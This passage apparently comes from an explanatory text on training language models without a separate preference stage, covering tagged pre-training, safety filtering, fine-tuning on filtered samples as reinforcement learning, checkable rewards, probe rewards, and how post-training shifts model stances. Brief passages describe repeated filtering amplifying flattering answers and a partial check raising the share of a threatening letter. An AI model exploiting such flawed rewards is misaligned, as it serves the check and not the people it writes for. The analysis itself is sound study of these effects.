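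This is good evidence for introducing judgements early but weak evidence against comparisons, because none of the reported fine-tuning runs used RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because its results were not competitive. The tags also covered only one quality at a time, so a toxicity scorer would presumably tag letter D as bad and letters A, B and C as good, even though one of those three has the wrong time limit.

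Later work applies automatic judgements on a much larger scale. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rates pre-training text for harm with two classifiers, one of them built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and uses the higher of the two scores to miss fewer harmful documents. This also flags more harmless ones. If each classifier caught 80% of harmful documents and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, the pair would catch 96% but wrongly flag almost 10%.

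At least one developer has combined data filtering with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pre-training data, then training a separate safety model from the same pre-trained checkpoint, with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers used this safety model as one of two teachers for the final model.

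Stories about honest AI assistants in the training text might also make a model more honest, because a model prompted to act as an AI assistant may draw on how assistants behave in that text. Someone would still have to decide which stories show good behaviour.

### Keeping the best of the model's own answers

A developer can also have the model answer each prompt several times, keep the good answers and fine-tune on those. Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that this is already a form of reinforcement learning, with the filter as the reward.

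Let R be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning maximizes J, the average of R over the answers that the model π writes. We can also write J as an average over answers from the original model π_ref:

J = E_ref[R × π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio gives

J ≥ E_ref[R × (1 + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x))]

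Only log π depends on the model being trained, and R removes every answer that failed the filter. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the answers that passed are as probable as possible. Fine-tuning on those answers makes them more probable, so it raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

J and the bound are equal at the start, but they separate as the model moves away from the original. Suppose 10% of the original answers are expert and the filter keeps only those. Both values start at 0.1. Once the model writes only expert answers, in their original proportions, J is 1 and the bound is only 0.33. This gap does no harm if the model can fit all the answers that passed, since both objectives are then at their maximum. But suppose the filter passes 20 equally good kinds of answer and the model always gives the same one. It gets the full reward despite the lack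 of variety, but its fine-tuning loss is infinite because it never gives the other 19.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each answer a weight that changes during training. A model trained with this weighting solved 66.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and did better than one trained on the same data without it.

*On the Generalization of SFT* agrees that fine-tuning implies a reward but argues that the reward is badly shaped. In Jiang and colleagues' formulation, the reward is largest for the least probable demonstrations. The paper proposes the remedy described earlier, multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability.

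Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found that this remedy can reinforce itself, because tokens the model already rates as probable get larger weights and so become still more probable. They instead took the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. In one test on medical questions, this gave 35.8% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But such weights carry over the original model's tendencies, which for the tenant's letter might include a flattering opening.

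### Several rounds of selection

According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a model trained without negative examples tends to stay close to whatever produced its training data, so it has to write new answers before it can improve much further. Repeated selection can still improve it a lot. Suppose a filter passes 90% of expert answers and 20% of all others. Fine-tuning on the answers that pass then multiplies the odds of an expert answer by 4.5. Starting from 10%, the share of expert answers rises to 33% after one round, 69% after two and 91% after three.

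In the ideal case, fine-tuning on filtered samples can give the same result as RLHF. It multiplies each answer's probability by the answer's chance of passing the filter, while RLHF multiplies it by exp(r/β). For the tenant's four letters with β = 1, if a filter passes every letter like A, 37% of those like B, 5% of those like C and 0.7% of those like D, a perfectly fine-tuned model writes them with probabilities of 0.768, 0.212, 0.019 and 0.001. These match the probabilities in the earlier table for RLHF, although this training never used a rejected letter.

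Real fine-tuning uses a limited number of examples and fits them imperfectly, so it can also raise the probability of bad letters that resemble good ones. Repetition also amplifies the filter's faults. If flattering letters pass twice as often as plain ones, three rounds multiply the ratio of flattering to plain letters by eight.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, the filter can be an answer key or a set of tests. A program can then check millions of answers without annotators to compare them. For many such tasks, this replaces preference training for correctness, but two correct proofs can still differ in how easy they are to follow.

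For open-ended requests, a check covers only part of what people want. Suppose a program accepts a letter to the landlord if it mentions 30 and 45 days and no other period, and that letters A, B and D all pass. The reference model writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Fine-tuning on the accepted letters removes C but raises the share of D, the threatening letter, from 10% to 12.5%, even though the check made no mistakes about dates. Amazon's Rufus-Air showed a similar limit, since its creative writing stayed weak until RLHF.

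A reward can also come from inside the model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and rewards Gemma 3 12B when they indicate that it has properly corrected or withdrawn a false statement. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections and retractions also helped, but less than reinforcement learning with the probes. The researchers ran the fine-tuning test only once. The method extends automatic rewards to free-form text, but the probes still have to be trained on examples to recognize a proper correction, and they test for truth rather than tone or length.

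### Which stage sets a model's opinions

A model that takes a stance on immigration is also choosing among fluent answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked such stances through post-training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two datasets, then trained them on comparisons with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, five times per question, and GPT-4o estimated how strongly each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality on the topic.

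Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat conversations raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions, but the models picked up the most common stance in each. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

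Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the usual comparisons then change little, because the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in style rather than stance. To test this, they had a language model write supportive and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. The table shows the change in support for immigration, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, the public set of comparisons described earlier, and after training on the new pairs with the supportive answer preferred.

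| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with opposite stances |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

The two columns may not start from the same fine-tuned model, but only DPO clearly responded to the stronger contrast. With PPO, the penalty for diverging from the reference model probably limited changes in stance, since weakening it allowed larger ones. The claim that ordinary comparisons barely matter is too strong, because SimPO with UltraFeedback raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points, compared with 38 from fine-tuning.

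The study is good evidence that demonstrations can set a model's opinions before any preference stage, and that comparisons teach little about an attribute the two answers share. The researchers did not study what pre-training contributes, and a model's stance is different from the quality of its answers. They cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues report a similar pattern for the safety of Google's Gemini models and attribute it mainly to fine-tuning.

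### Where the ranking comes from

Each of these methods can make good answers more likely without a separate stage of training on comparisons, but each still relies on a judgement that some answers are better than others.

| Method | Source of the ranking | How it enters training or use |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | Readers' votes and the researchers' taste | Choice of demonstrations |
| URIAL | The researchers' view of what people like about ChatGPT | Examples in the prompt |
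| Tagged pre-training | An automatic scorer | Tags in the text |
| Selected samples | Whoever or whatever runs the filter | Choice of the model's own answers |
| Checkable tasks | Answer keys and tests | Reward, or choice of answers |

A developer can skip the preference stage and still rely on another developer's. Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's examples on ChatGPT's structured, polite answers, and they suspect that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists comes from a reward model trained on human feedback. WildChat's neutral answers have a similar origin, because they came from GPT-3.5.

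The disagreement so far is mostly about the form of the training signal. Nobody in it has shown that a model can learn which answers people prefer when neither the loss nor the text contains any judgement about that. The form still matters. For example, a filter treats an answer that barely passes the same as an excellent one, while a comparison can help even when both answers are mediocre. A developer with an answer key or a few superb writers may reasonably do without comparisons for the tasks these cover.

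There is also a substantive disagreement about whether anyone needs to collect new judgements. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant on a base model's own labels, which is the best evidence that new judgements may not be needed. But those labels can reflect only judgements that the base model learned from existing text. People have written all kinds of advice about how long a letter should be, or how friendly it should be to a landlord who is 15 days late returning the deposit, so a developer has to pick a default or ask the users.
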